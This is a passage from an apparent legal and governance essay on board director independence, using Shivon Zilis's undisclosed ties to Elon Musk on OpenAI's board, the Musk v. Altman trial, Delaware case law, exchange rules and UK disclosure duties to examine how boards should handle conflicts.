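If these premises hold, the board lacked information it needed when it relied on her, even if she did nothing wrong. Altman and Brockman had told the board about their stakes in Helion, an energy company, when OpenAI considered a deal with it, so the directors could at least take those interests into account.

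One objection is that the board already knew the important part, that Zilis was close to Musk, because she worked for him, by her account for up to 100 hours a week. This weakens the third premise. But an employee can resign and lose the reason to favour an employer, while a parent can't end the connection that way. If Brockman's account is right, some directors had accepted Zilis as a colleague who worked for Musk but wanted to remove her once they learned that he was the father of her children. Their change of judgment is evidence that the tie was material.

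Zilis replied that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with Musk once she was on the board. When a lawyer asked whether her job had included funneling information to him, she answered "Certainly not". Gold, summarising the evidence at trial, wrote that she served as a conduit until Musk started his own AI company in 2023, so her testimony may not fully match the documents. Even if her denial is accurate, it addresses whether she leaked information, while the fifth premise concerns who got to judge the risk of a leak. Before July 2022 the other directors had no reason to ask her how she kept her private life separate from her board work.

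Her denial also covers only information passing from OpenAI to Musk. OpenAI alleged that Zilis knew of Musk's plan for a competitor before the public did, while she was still a director. If so, the board lacked information it badly needed, even if she told Musk nothing about OpenAI. Her text about the effort becoming "well known" is consistent with that allegation, but also with her having learned of the plan only shortly before the public did. Nobody has established when she learned of it.

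Brockman's trust in her is harder to weigh. He and Altman were her friends, and they were helping to choose a member of the board that supervised them. Their decision rested partly on her description of her relationship with Musk as platonic. Musk's lawyer told the court that it had been "at times a romantic relationship", and Zilis testified to a brief romantic involvement years before she joined the board. She may have accurately described the relationship as it stood in 2022 but told the directors less of its history than they would have wanted.

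Still, the best evidence that the secret did not do great damage is Brockman's testimony that the board kept Zilis when it learned the truth. The board might well have done the same in 2021, in which case the secret denied it a chance to take precautions but did not change who sat on it.

Her defenders can also point to her votes for two large Microsoft deals, one in 2021 and one in 2023. Musk later called the 2023 deal the moment the founders "stole the charity". These votes are good evidence that she was not simply following his orders, but weaker evidence about the effect of secrecy, because the board knew about the children by 2023. The 2021 vote was closer to the period of secrecy, but Musk had not yet attacked the deals, and a vote shows more independence when it goes against a wish already expressed. Hinchliffe reports that when a lawyer asked Zilis whether her loyalties were divided,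 she said that she "had an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity". This was also OpenAI's mission, but a director may sincerely believe in it while misjudging how much someone close to her affects her view of the best outcome.

On balance, the argument establishes a flaw in how the board worked but leaves open whether any decision would have been different without it. The evidence on safety decisions is even weaker. Zilis testified that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without first informing the board, so the directors made no decision about that release that a private obligation could have distorted.

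### What the trial decided

Musk filed his case in federal court in August 2024. He said that Altman and Brockman had taken the $38 million he gave to a charity and used it to build a for-profit business, and that Microsoft had helped them. OpenAI replied that Musk had known about its plans for years and sued only after he became a competitor.

Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to exclude evidence about his relationship with Zilis. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 25 March 2026) calls the relationship "highly relevant" to Zilis's credibility and to her role as a conduit between Musk and OpenAI. The order decided what jurors could hear, not whether Zilis had passed on the board's secrets or lacked independence. It also warned the lawyers that too much questioning on the subject could become unfair.

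The case depended on whether Musk had sued within the three years allowed for a claim of breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that he had waited too long, since his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company was formed in 2019. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until the 2023 Microsoft deal. The judge twice declined to settle the point before trial because the parties disagreed about the facts, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) shows that she left it to the jury.

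The first of the eight questions on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued in time. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) explains that he had to have learned of the alleged breach after August 2021, or after November 2021 for his claim against Microsoft. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and they did not answer the other questions. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims.

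The jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI's founders had done anything wrong, or whether Musk's own conduct should defeat his claims, a defence known as "unclean hands". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) says the defence rested on Musk's efforts to hire OpenAI's employees for a rival business. OpenAI's lawyers had presented Zilis as an ally who helped him with those efforts, so jurors who reached the defence would have had to consider her dealings with him, but only to judge his conduct. Zilis was not a defendant, and no court has ruled on whether she was independent or met her duties as a director.

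Her testimony did bear on the deadline. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, took her through documents showing that Musk knew of the for-profit subsidiary and had considered investing in it. This makes it harder to know whom to believe about Zilis's years on the board. The more she had told Musk while she was a director, the earlier he would have known of OpenAI's plans, and the weaker his case would have been. Musk therefore had an interest in her denial, and OpenAI had an interest in making her look like an informant. Neither side had reason to ask what the other directors would have done had they known, which is the most important question for governance.

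Gonzalez Rogers also kept most argument about AI safety out of the trial and said the case was not about that. She excluded the decisions the two attorneys general had made about OpenAI's restructuring, partly because nobody from their offices would be there to answer questions.

Musk said he would appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the deadline was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The jury's advisory role complicates the appeal, because such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). A successful appeal would revive Musk's claims against OpenAI, its founders and Microsoft, but Zilis's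 independence would still be a side issue.

### Silence owed to one person and candour to another

Directors often keep other people's secrets, most of which have nothing to do with the board. But when a secret would change how the board treats the director or decides a question, the director owes silence to the person who confided it and candour to the board, and neither can release the director from the duty owed to the other.

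A director who promises secrecy to someone else still owes the company the same duties. Under *Weinberger*, even a seat on a second board does not excuse a director from those duties, and a private contract looks like a weaker excuse. But the promise is usually a valid contract, and a director who breaks it may have to pay damages. A director who stays on the board while holding a relevant secret will therefore fail either the company or the person who was promised secrecy.

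A director can often tell the board who the other party is and roughly what the promise concerns, so that colleagues can take precautions, but Zilis could not easily have done this. She had recently had twins, and if she had told the board that she had a confidentiality agreement with Elon Musk about a family matter, her colleagues would have guessed that he was the father. Only Musk could release her from the promise, and he was also the person the board needed to know about. Most confidentiality agreements are less awkward, because the other party doesn't care whether a board learns that the agreement exists.

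Four courses are open to a director in this position, and they suit different secrets.

**Declining the seat.** A candidate who has already made the promise can refuse to join the board and need not say why. No one has to break a contract, and the board never relies on a director it can't assess. This was probably not available to Zilis, whose promise seems to have come after her appointment. The equivalent would have been to resign before signing, and the board would have lost one of its few members who had followed OpenAI since its early days. Insisting on this course would harm an AI company more than most companies, because many of the people who understand advanced models have worked for a laboratory or advised one, and have signed confidentiality agreements. If all of them declined, the remaining directors might struggle to follow a Safeguards Report.

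**Obtaining a release.** The director can ask the other party for permission to tell the board, in confidence, as much as it needs to know. The best time to ask is before signing, when the director can still decline to sign. A single sentence in the contract allowing disclosure to any board on which the director sits would be enough. Musk had been an OpenAI director and would have understood the request. He might still have refused, because every additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely, and the concern for the children's safety was serious. But Zilis would then have known before she signed that she had to choose between the promise and the board seat.

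**Telling only the board's counsel.** A lawyer can assess the secret and tell the directors only what precaution to take. OpenAI's counsel could have advised the board to keep Zilis away from papers about Musk, his companies and staff he might recruit, without saying why. This would have protected her family's privacy better than telling the whole board. Telling the lawyer still breaks the promise unless the contract allows it. The lawyer also works for the organisation, not the director, so the director can't be sure the lawyer will keep the secret. A lawyer who takes daily instructions from the chief executive is a poor choice when the chief executive is the director's friend. Outside counsel who answers to the non-executive directors would be safer.

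A director can **withdraw without giving reasons**, leaving the room for certain items. This keeps the promise and prevents a tainted vote. But the director is still the only judge of which items the secret affects, so the weakness in OpenAI's position before July 2022 would have remained. A director who always leaves when Musk comes up also reveals something to colleagues. Withdrawal works for one or two items, but Musk's interests touched OpenAI's funding, staff and structure, and once he was planning a competitor they touched nearly everything. Zilis would have had to withdraw from most of the agenda, which is little different from resigning.

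A director can do better than withdrawing silently by telling the board how strong the tie is without saying what it is. Zilis might have asked the board to treat her, on any matter involving Musk, as it would treat a member of his family. The other directors, rather than Zilis alone, could then have set limits on her role. The request would have hinted strongly at the truth and perhaps breached her agreement, but it would have revealed less than stating the fact outright.

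When the secret is a personal tie, release from the promise is the best course, and disclosure to independent counsel is a reasonable substitute if the contract permits it. The order of preference changes when the secret concerns the decision itself. If the secret is a rival laboratory's failed training method, recusal leaves the other directors uninformed, and counsel can't warn them without revealing the method. Declining the seat would spare the director the conflict but wouldn't protect the people the method might harm.

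In such a case, only a release from the promise of secrecy helps, and it should be agreed before anyone knows what the secret will be. A laboratory that hires an outside adviser could agree at the start that the adviser may warn another board of a specific danger without naming the source or describing the technology. Rival laboratories might accept such a clause more readily than it seems, since any of them could one day need the warning.

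If there is no such clause and the rival refuses permission, the director can resign, but the board will still not get the warning. Otherwise, the director must either break the contract and pay damages or watch colleagues approve something the director believes is dangerous. The people at risk never agreed to the contract, which is a strong reason to break it when the danger is severe and the director's evidence is good. A director who foresees this conflict should ask for the clause before signing.

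## How courts and codes decide whether a director is independent

Even if OpenAI's directors had known in 2021 that Elon Musk was the father of Zilis's children, they would still have had to decide whether she could independently judge matters that concerned him. Delaware judges assess independence for one director and one decision at a time, after looking at the whole relationship. Stock exchanges and governance codes rely more on lists of ties that count against a director. The two methods often lead to different conclusions about friends. Since 2025, Delaware law has given the exchanges' lists more weight.

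### Interest and independence

A director is interested in a decision if they could personally gain or lose from it, such as whether the company sues them. Independence concerns the director's ties to other people. In *Beam v. Stewart*, Veasey (2004) wrote that a director is independent if they decide on the corporate merits of the subject rather than under "extraneous considerations or influences".

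A director can therefore have no interest in a decision and still lack independence. Strine's *Sandys Ex Rel. Zynga Inc. v. Pincus* (2016), an opinion for the Delaware Supreme Court, provides an example. In 2012 Zynga, which makes online games, exempted some insiders from its rule that they wait until three days after an earnings announcement to sell shares. They sold 20.3 million shares for $236.7 million, and within about three months the price had fallen by almost three-quarters. Mark Pincus, who controlled Zynga, was one of the sellers, so he had an interest in whether the company sued over the sales. Ellen Siminoff joined the board later and had no part in the sales. But she and her husband co-owned a small plane with Pincus, and the court doubted that she could decide impartially whether to sue him.

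A director's tie to someone matters only when that person has a stake in the decision. Veasey told judges to ask of each director, "independent from whom and independent for what purpose?" A director's independence can therefore change from one agenda item to the next.

Most Delaware rulings on directors' personal ties come from derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or managers. Because the claim belongs to the company, the stockholder must normally ask the board to bring it. The court excuses the stockholder from asking if at least half of the directors could not have considered the request impartially. Montgomery-Reeves (2021), in *United Food and Com Workers Union*, a case about Facebook, set out the test for each director. A director is not impartial if they gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct,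 face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lack independence from someone in either position. Judges presume that directors are independent, so the stockholder must allege specific facts that create a reasonable doubt about it, usually before they can question the directors under oath.

### Whose view decides whether a tie matters

A benefit or tie disqualifies a director only if it is material. The leading case on how to judge materiality arose from the investor Ronald Perelman's 1982 bid for Technicolor, a film processor. Perelman approached the company through one of its directors, Fred Sullivan. Before they met, Sullivan ordered 10,000 Technicolor shares, and he told none of the other directors about the approach. Technicolor's chief executive and Perelman later agreed that Sullivan would receive a $150,000 finder's fee if the deal closed. The board learned of the fee and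 approved a sale at $23 a share. Cinerama, which owned about 4% of the stock, sued.

The trial judge found that the fee would have swayed a "reasonable person" in Sullivan's position but had not tainted the board's collective decision. Cinerama wanted a much stricter rule, under which any benefit that other stockholders did not share would be enough. Horsey (1993), in *Cede & Co. v. Technicolor, Inc.*, rejected that rule and still required the benefit to be material, but called the reasonable-person standard "unhelpful and, indeed, confusing". He also held that one director's self-interest does not by itself deprive the whole board of the protection of the business judgment rule. The Delaware Supreme Court settled in 1995 on an "actual person" standard, under which a judge asks whether the benefit would affect the particular director who received it.

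Under the actual-person standard, courts consider a director's unusual attachments as well as their wealth. Most people would not let a tie to their old college affect a vote, but a director who chairs the college's fundraising appeal might.

A test based on the actual director is hard to apply because nobody can see into that director's mind. Strine, then a trial judge, conceded in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003) that courts must often rely on how a reasonable person in the director's position would behave. Courts thus use the standard that Horsey rejected to make inferences about the actual director. A board has an advantage over a judge because it can ask a colleague about income, friendships and plans before the decision is made.

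### Personal ties in five Delaware cases

The *Oracle* case began with stock sales by four of the software company's directors in January 2001. Larry Ellison, the chief executive, sold more than $894 million worth. On 1 March Oracle announced that it would miss its forecasts, and the share price fell 21% in a day. Stockholders accused the four of insider trading. Oracle then formed a special litigation committee, which had the board's full power to pursue or drop the claims. Its two members, Joseph Grundfest and Hector Garcia-Molina, had joined the board after the sales. Their lawyers interviewed seventy witnesses, and the committee wrote a 1,110-page report recommending that Oracle drop the claims.

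Both committee members were professors at Stanford University. So was one of the accused, Michael Boskin, who had taught Grundfest. Another of the accused, Donald Lucas, had directed millions of dollars to Stanford, where a conference centre bore his name. Ellison had discussed funding a proposed $170 million scholarship programme there. The committee's report left out many of these ties, which the plaintiffs learned of only through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

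The committee replied that both men had tenure, so nobody could punish them for recommending a lawsuit. Strine answered with the example of two rich, strong-willed brothers on the same board. Neither controls the other, but no sensible person would let one investigate the other. He was concerned that Grundfest's connection to Boskin would be on Grundfest's mind, whether it made him more lenient than a stranger or harsher. The committee had the burden of proving its independence, and it failed. In 2004, with fuller evidence, Strine ruled for the accused directors on the insider trading claims. The committee had reached the same result, although its ties had made its recommendation unreliable.

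Veasey's court was less receptive to arguments based on friendship in *Beam v. Stewart*. Monica Beam, who held shares in Martha Stewart's media company, claimed that Stewart had damaged it by illegally selling shares in ImClone, a drug company. Stewart and the company's president could not be impartial, so Beam needed to cast doubt on only one more of the six directors. She alleged that Darla Moore was a longstanding friend of Stewart, had attended the same wedding reception, and had appeared with her in a *Fortune* article about their friendship. She also alleged that Naomi Seligman had contacted a publisher at Stewart's request about an unflattering biography. Stewart held 94% of the votes, so all the directors owed their seats to her.

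Veasey found this insufficient. He held that directors who move in the same circles and call each other close friends remain independent unless the facts suggest that they would sooner risk their reputation than the relationship. The trial judge had thought Moore's position "quite a close call", but Veasey did not think it was close. He distinguished *Oracle* mainly by the burden of proof, because Beam had to allege facts that created doubt about the directors' independence, while Oracle's committee had to prove its own. He also noted that Beam had not used her right to inspect the company's records before suing.

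In *Delaware County Employees Retirement Fund v. Sanchez* (2015), the same court found a friendship that was close enough. Stockholders of an energy company objected to its deal with a private company that the chairman's family owned. Two of the five directors were insiders, so the case turned on an outside director, Alan Jackson. Hunton's *Relationships Outside the Company Can Cause Conflicts of Interest* lists the allegations about him:

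- He and the chairman had been close friends for more than five decades.
- He had given $12,500 to the chairman's campaign for governor.
- His director's fees made up 30–40% of his income.
- He and his brother were executives of another company, in which the chairman was the largest stockholder.

The trial judge had dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court considered the friendship and the money together and reversed. According to *Delaware Court Refinement of Director Independence Analysis* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015), the court contrasted such "deeper human friendships" with the "thin social-circle" kind in *Beam*.

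In the Zynga case, the stockholder had described the shared plane as a business relationship, but Strine saw it as a sign of friendship, because families who own a plane together must plan its use closely and are probably intimate friends. The court also doubted the independence of two directors who were partners in the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which held 9.2% of Zynga and had invested in a company that Pincus's wife co-founded. Zynga's own board had declined to class the two as independent under Nasdaq's rules. In dissent, Karen Valihura objected that the complaint contained nothing about how much the plane mattered to its owners, or about the size and profits of Kleiner Perkins's investments.

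*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell. The court had to decide whether W. J. Rankin, a director and former chief financial officer, could impartially consider a suit against the company's managers. He had worked there for 28 years and retired in 2014, according to Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker. The Texas Lawbook reports that the Kruse family, Blue Bell's main stockholders, had helped to raise over $450,000 to name a building at a local college after him. The trial judge gave weight to Rankin's earlier vote against the chief executive, Paul Kruse, over whether to separate the posts of chairman and chief executive. Atkins and Lockwood note in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* that the Supreme Court reversed unanimously. It inferred that Rankin owed his career to the family, and thought that a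 vote about job titles was a poor guide to whether he would sue one of the Kruses.

### The pattern and its exceptions

The extreme cases are fairly clear. Attending the same parties, being called friends and appearing in a magazine article about the friendship do not disqualify a director. A fifty-year friendship does if the director also depends on the friend for income, and so does owing a career to one family. Judges are supposed to weigh the facts together instead of dismissing them one by one.

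Courts are also most suspicious when the question is whether to sue. Strine thought it easier to refuse a friend's proposal than to accuse the friend of serious wrongdoing. A vote to halt an AI model falls between the two. It involves no accusation, but the chief executive could lose more money and standing than in many lawsuits. A director too close to the chief executive to vote on suing them is probably also too close to vote on a halt the chief executive strongly opposes.

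Between the extremes, the rulings are hard to reconcile. Strine acknowledged in 2003 that Delaware courts had treated family ties inconsistently and that some had given little weight to friendship. Moore was treated as independent despite a published account of her friendship with Stewart, but Siminoff was not, because the court inferred a friendship from one shared asset. In *Sanchez*, *Sandys* and *Marchand*, the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed with the trial judge about the same allegations. In 2021 it found the alleged ties between Facebook's directors and Mark Zuckerberg too weak to cast doubt on the directors' independence.

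The result depends partly on what the plaintiff has found out. Strine criticized the Zynga plaintiff for not requesting records about the board's independence and not searching the internet properly. The rulings therefore reflect the ties that a plaintiff can document, and a director may have others. Strine also wrote four of these five opinions, so the stricter view of friendship comes largely from one judge, who left the court in 2019.

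An early ruling that a director may lack independence settles little about what happened. Willkie's *Delaware Chancery Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Oracle Shareholder Derivative Action* (2018) reports that another judge let a later suit about Ellison proceed because he doubted that the board was independent of Ellison, Oracle's founder. In 2023, after a trial, the same judge ruled for Ellison.

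### *Match* and the 2025 amendments

Uncertainty about personal ties began to matter more with *In re Match Group* (2024). The internet company IAC controlled Match, which owns Tinder, until the two separated in 2020, and some of Match's stockholders said the terms favored IAC. A committee of three directors had negotiated the separation, and the stockholders other than IAC had approved it. The trial court saw reason to doubt that one committee member, a former IAC executive, was independent of IAC, but thought it was enough for a majority of the committee to be independent.

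The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. It held that when a controlling stockholder receives a benefit that the others do not, the company can avoid entire fairness review only by using both an independent committee and a vote of the other stockholders. Every member of the committee must be independent, so one director's old loyalty could now expose a transaction to a trial over its fairness.

The legislature responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, which Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) calls an effort to win back companies that were thinking of leaving Delaware. The bill rewrote section 144 of the corporation statute, which covers transactions in which directors, officers or controlling stockholders have a conflict of interest. A controlling stockholder's deal now needs approval by either the committee or the stockholder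 vote, or by both if it takes the company private. Courts cannot award damages or issue an order over a transaction that meets the conditions. The committee's approval now counts even if one member turns out to have a conflict, as long as the board had determined that each member was disinterested and a majority of the members who actually were disinterested approved the deal.

Section 144 also now requires courts to presume that a director of a listed company is disinterested in a transaction if the director is not a party to it and the board has found the director independent under the stock exchange's criteria. If the deal involves a controlling stockholder, the board must also find the director independent of that stockholder. A challenger can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship.

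Friendship can still count as a material relationship, because the statute defines the term to include any tie that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. That wording also brings back some of the reasonable-person reasoning that Horsey found confusing, although the test concerns the particular director's judgment.

Stockholders challenged the bill under Delaware's constitution, and in February 2026 the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held that the bill neither unlawfully removes the Court of Chancery's power to grant equitable relief nor unlawfully eliminates claims that already existed. Neff, Gerber and colleagues report in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* that critics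 had called the bill contrary to Delaware law as well as unconstitutional. The ruling did not settle how much evidence of a friendship will overcome the presumption.

The main argument for the presumption is predictability, which Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) and Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) both emphasise. A board must choose its committee before a deal, but a court may judge the members' friendships years later. In three of the five cases above, trial judges and the Supreme Court read the same allegations differently, so a careful lawyer could not have told those boards in advance which directors a court would find independent. Too much suspicion also excludes experienced people in fields where most people have worked together, such as advanced AI.

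The argument against relying on exchange criteria is that they can miss personal ties. Zynga's board classed Siminoff as independent under Nasdaq's rules in the same 2013 filing that disclosed the plane. Under the new section 144, a judge hearing a challenge to a transaction involving Pincus would begin by presuming that she was disinterested. The plaintiff in *Sandys*, whose complaint had a single sentence about the plane, might well have lost. Plaintiffs also have little access to facts about friendships. The 2025 bill limited the records that stockholders can inspect, though they can still inspect the questionnaires that directors fill in about their independence. Companies therefore have a reason not to ask directors about friendships, because the answers could be used to defeat the presumption.

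The presumption gives lawyers useful predictability when they plan a deal, and it can be overcome. But its fairness depends on whether the board asked about personal ties before declaring a director independent, and the statute does not require the board to ask. The presumption will seldom apply directly to a safety decision, which is rarely a transaction with a director or controlling stockholder, and it never applies to an unlisted laboratory. The greater danger is that boards will treat independence under stock exchange rules as proof that a director is independent for every purpose.

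### What the lists catch

Exchange rules matter mainly when a company appoints directors and fills key committees, while state law matters when someone challenges a decision, as Elberg, Laukitis and Mayer-Cesiano (2022) explain. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq both require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Under the Nasdaq list that Strine quoted in 2016, these facts disqualify a director:

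- The company employed the director at any time in the past three years, or employed a family member as an executive officer.
- The director or a family member accepted more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of the past three years, apart from board fees and a few other exceptions.
- The director or a family member is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of an organisation that does substantial business with the company. The threshold is 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more.
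- The director or a family member is an executive elsewhere, and one of the company's executives sits on that employer's pay committee.
- The director or a family member is a partner in the company's outside auditor, or recently worked on its audit.

The NYSE's list is similar. On both exchanges, the board must also decide whether a director whom the list does not disqualify has another relationship that would compromise their judgment. In 2003 the NYSE told boards to consider charitable and family relationships, among others, because no list could foresee every conflict. So exchange rules also include an open standard, but directors apply it to their own colleagues, as OpenAI's directors do.

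The lists mostly cover ties to the company and its managers. If Nasdaq's list had applied to OpenAI's nonprofit, Zilis would probably have passed. She had been an unpaid adviser, and Musk was neither an executive nor a director of OpenAI when she joined the board. Directors could have identified the problem only by applying the open standard, and only if they knew about the children.

Companies must comply with the provisions of the Financial Reporting Council's UK Corporate Governance Code or explain why they have not. Provision 10 lists circumstances that are likely to impair a director's independence, or could appear to. They include employment by the company in the past five years, a material business relationship with it in the past three, close family ties with its directors, advisers or senior employees, significant links with other directors through other companies or bodies, and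 representing a significant shareholder. Serving more than nine years on the board is also listed, because long service can create loyalty. A board may still call such a director independent if it clearly explains why. Under Provision 7, boards should manage conflicts of interest and prevent third parties from overriding independent judgment.

The *G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023), which offer guidance to governments and regulators, call for boards capable of objective independent judgment and for enough independent directors to handle tasks where conflicts may arise. They suggest that countries supplement lists of disqualifying ties with descriptions of the qualities that make a director independent. They also call on directors to disclose material interests they hold on behalf of third parties.

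The table compares how these standards would treat the five kinds of private obligation, assuming that the board or court knows about them.

| Private obligation | Delaware case law | NYSE and Nasdaq | UK Code | G20/OECD Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about a vote | Caught | Not listed; left to the board's judgment | Caught by provision 7, and by provision 10 if the director represents a significant shareholder | Caught by the general principle |
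| Pay from a third party | Caught if material to that director | Mostly missed unless the payer does substantial business with the company | Provision 7 covers the payer's influence | Caught as an interest to disclose |
| Confidentiality agreement | Caught only if it shows a deeper tie | Missed by the list | Not listed | Not specifically covered |
| Personal tie | Caught if close enough | Close family of executives; friends left to the board's judgment | Close family listed; friends left to the board's judgment | Caught by the general principle |
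| Duty to another organisation | Caught if the two organisations' interests conflict | Caught only above a payment threshold or through linked pay committees | Most shared directorships and shareholder representatives listed | Caught as an interest to disclose |

The open standards cover more, but a director can know in advance what will count only from the lists. The UK Code combines the two better than the exchange rules do, because a board that overrides the list has to give its reasons in public. All four standards are weakest on confidentiality agreements, because the people applying them look for a reason the director might favour someone, and a promise of secrecy need not create one.

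### Evidence that social ties change decisions

Judges have largely relied on their own sense of human nature. Strine noted in *Oracle* that neither side had cited any social science about how people behave in institutions. A later study, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim's *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), compared each director's background with the chief executive's at the hundred largest US companies in the *Fortune* ranking from 1996 to 2005. It looked at universities, military service, region of origin, academic discipline, industry and connections through other directors, and counted a director who shared several of these as socially tied.

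By the conventional test, which considers only financial and family ties, 87% of the boards had an independent majority. When Hwang and Kim also excluded socially tied directors, the figure fell to 62%. Companies whose boards passed both tests paid their chief executives significantly less than companies whose boards passed only the conventional one. The companies that passed both also linked pay more closely to performance and were more likely to replace the chief executive when results were poor.

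Those findings suggest that a quarter of the boards would have looked independent on an exchange checklist but monitored the chief executive less strictly. The listed traits are an imperfect measure of social ties, though, because two people from the same region and university may never have met, and close friends may share none of the traits. The sample contains only very large companies. The associations do not prove that the ties caused the higher pay, because a powerful chief executive might obtain both generous pay and a friendly board.

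Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate studied a larger sample, the S&P 1500 companies, in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012). They found that powerful chief executives were more likely to get directors with whom they had ties. To test whether the ties themselves reduced company value, they looked at boards that changed because a director died or retired, since a chief executive has less control over the timing of those departures. Ties still reduced value, especially where other checks on management were weak. Companies with more ties also made more acquisitions that destroyed value.

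A chief executive may speak more openly to directors who are friends, who can then give better advice. Breno Schmidt's *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions* (2015) found that investors reacted better to acquisitions by companies with socially tied boards when the board's advice was likely to be valuable, and worse when the company most needed monitoring. An AI company's board also needs candour from its chief executive, but in deciding whether to halt a release it is mainly monitoring, and Schmidt's results suggest that friends are less suitable for that role. None of these researchers studied safety decisions, so applying their results to AI boards means assuming that directors who are lenient about pay and acquisitions will also be lenient about risk.

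## The duty to tell the board, and cases in which directors did not

A board usually learns about a director's outside ties from that director, so company law requires directors to tell one another about their conflicts. In both Britain and Delaware, the other directors should have this information before they decide, and it must be full enough for them to work out what the conflict means. American lawyers often use "duty of disclosure" for the separate duty to give stockholders the facts before they vote. A director who hides an interest from the board can breach that duty too, because the board then passes incomplete facts on to the stockholders.

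### What British directors must declare

The *Companies Act 2006* treats a conflict over a deal with the company differently from other conflicts.

| Section | Situation | What the director must do | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | The director's interests or other duties conflict, or possibly may conflict, with the company's, other than over a deal with the company | Avoid the situation, or get the other directors to authorise it | Civil claim by the company |
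| 177 | The company is considering a deal in which the director has a direct or indirect interest | Declare the interest to the other directors before the company enters the deal | Civil claim by the company |
| 182 | The company has already entered such a deal | Declare the interest as soon as is reasonably practicable | Criminal offence, punishable by a fine |

A declaration must give the "nature and extent" of the interest, so a director with an interest in a supplier has to say what it is and how large. The government's *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* add that it is not enough to state that an interest exists, or to tell the shareholders instead of the board.

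If the facts change after a director's first declaration but before the company signs, the director must correct the declaration. Once the company has signed, section 182 of the *Companies Act 2006* applies to any interest the director has not yet declared. A director with a lasting tie can instead give a general notice, which tells the board to treat them as interested in any future deal with a named company or person. The notice must state the nature of the connection, so it would have been almost useless to a director who had promised secrecy, as Zilis had.

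Directors need not declare an interest that nobody could reasonably expect to cause a conflict, or one that their colleagues already know about or ought to know about. Both exceptions depend on what is reasonable, so a director's own belief that an interest is trivial is no defence.

Section 175 does not mention declarations, but it has a similar effect because the director must put the matter to the board to get it authorised. The other directors of a private company can authorise a conflict unless the constitution prevents it, while those of a public company can do so only if the constitution allows it. The votes of the director concerned, and of any other interested director, do not count. The section covers conflicts between two duties as well as conflicts of interest, so it applies to dual fiduciaries.

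These rules suit deals better than safety decisions. If an AI company buys chips from a supplier in which a director holds shares, section 177 requires the director to declare that interest. If the board is deciding whether to release a model that will need large numbers of that supplier's chips, section 177 does not apply because there is no deal with the company, although the director may gain just as much. Section 175 probably covers this director, but the board can authorise the conflict once, in general terms, and the Act does not then require the director to mention it again when the board considers the release.

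### When one hidden interest costs the board its protection

Delaware has no general statute requiring directors to declare their interests. Judges derive the duty from directors' fiduciary duties and enforce it largely by reviewing the board's decision more strictly. Potter Anderson's *City of Fort Myers General Employees’ Pension Fund v. Haley* describes it as a duty of candour, under which directors must tell their colleagues material facts and must not use their position to further private interests.

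The main rule comes from the last stage of the Technicolor litigation, in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Cinerama, Inc. v. Technicolor, Inc.* (1995). If a majority of the directors who approve a deal have a material interest in it, the court applies entire fairness. If only a minority do, the board keeps the protection of the business judgment rule unless the plaintiff proves one of the following:

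- The interested director controls or dominates the whole board.
- The interested director did not tell the board about the interest, and a reasonable board member would have thought it a significant fact in evaluating the deal.

Under the second test, a judge applies the actual-person standard, which the court approved in the same decision, to decide whether an interest is material to the director who has it. The judge then decides whether the board needed to know by asking whether a reasonable colleague would have wanted to know. Using two standards is sensible because a director may know their own susceptibility better than anyone but is badly placed to judge what would worry the others.

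Technicolor's board passed this test. Fred Sullivan, the director who received a $150,000 finder's fee, had a material interest, but the board knew of the fee and a large majority of its members had no conflict. The directors still lost the protection of the business judgment rule because they had approved the sale without informing themselves properly. They then had to prove that the sale was entirely fair, and they did. Their negotiators had raised the bid from $15 a share to $23, more than double the earlier market price according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Cinerama, Inc. v. Technicolor, Inc.*, and the trial judge had valued the shares at $21.60. A board that loses the rule's protection can still win, but it may have to go through a long trial first.

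### A tip during an auction

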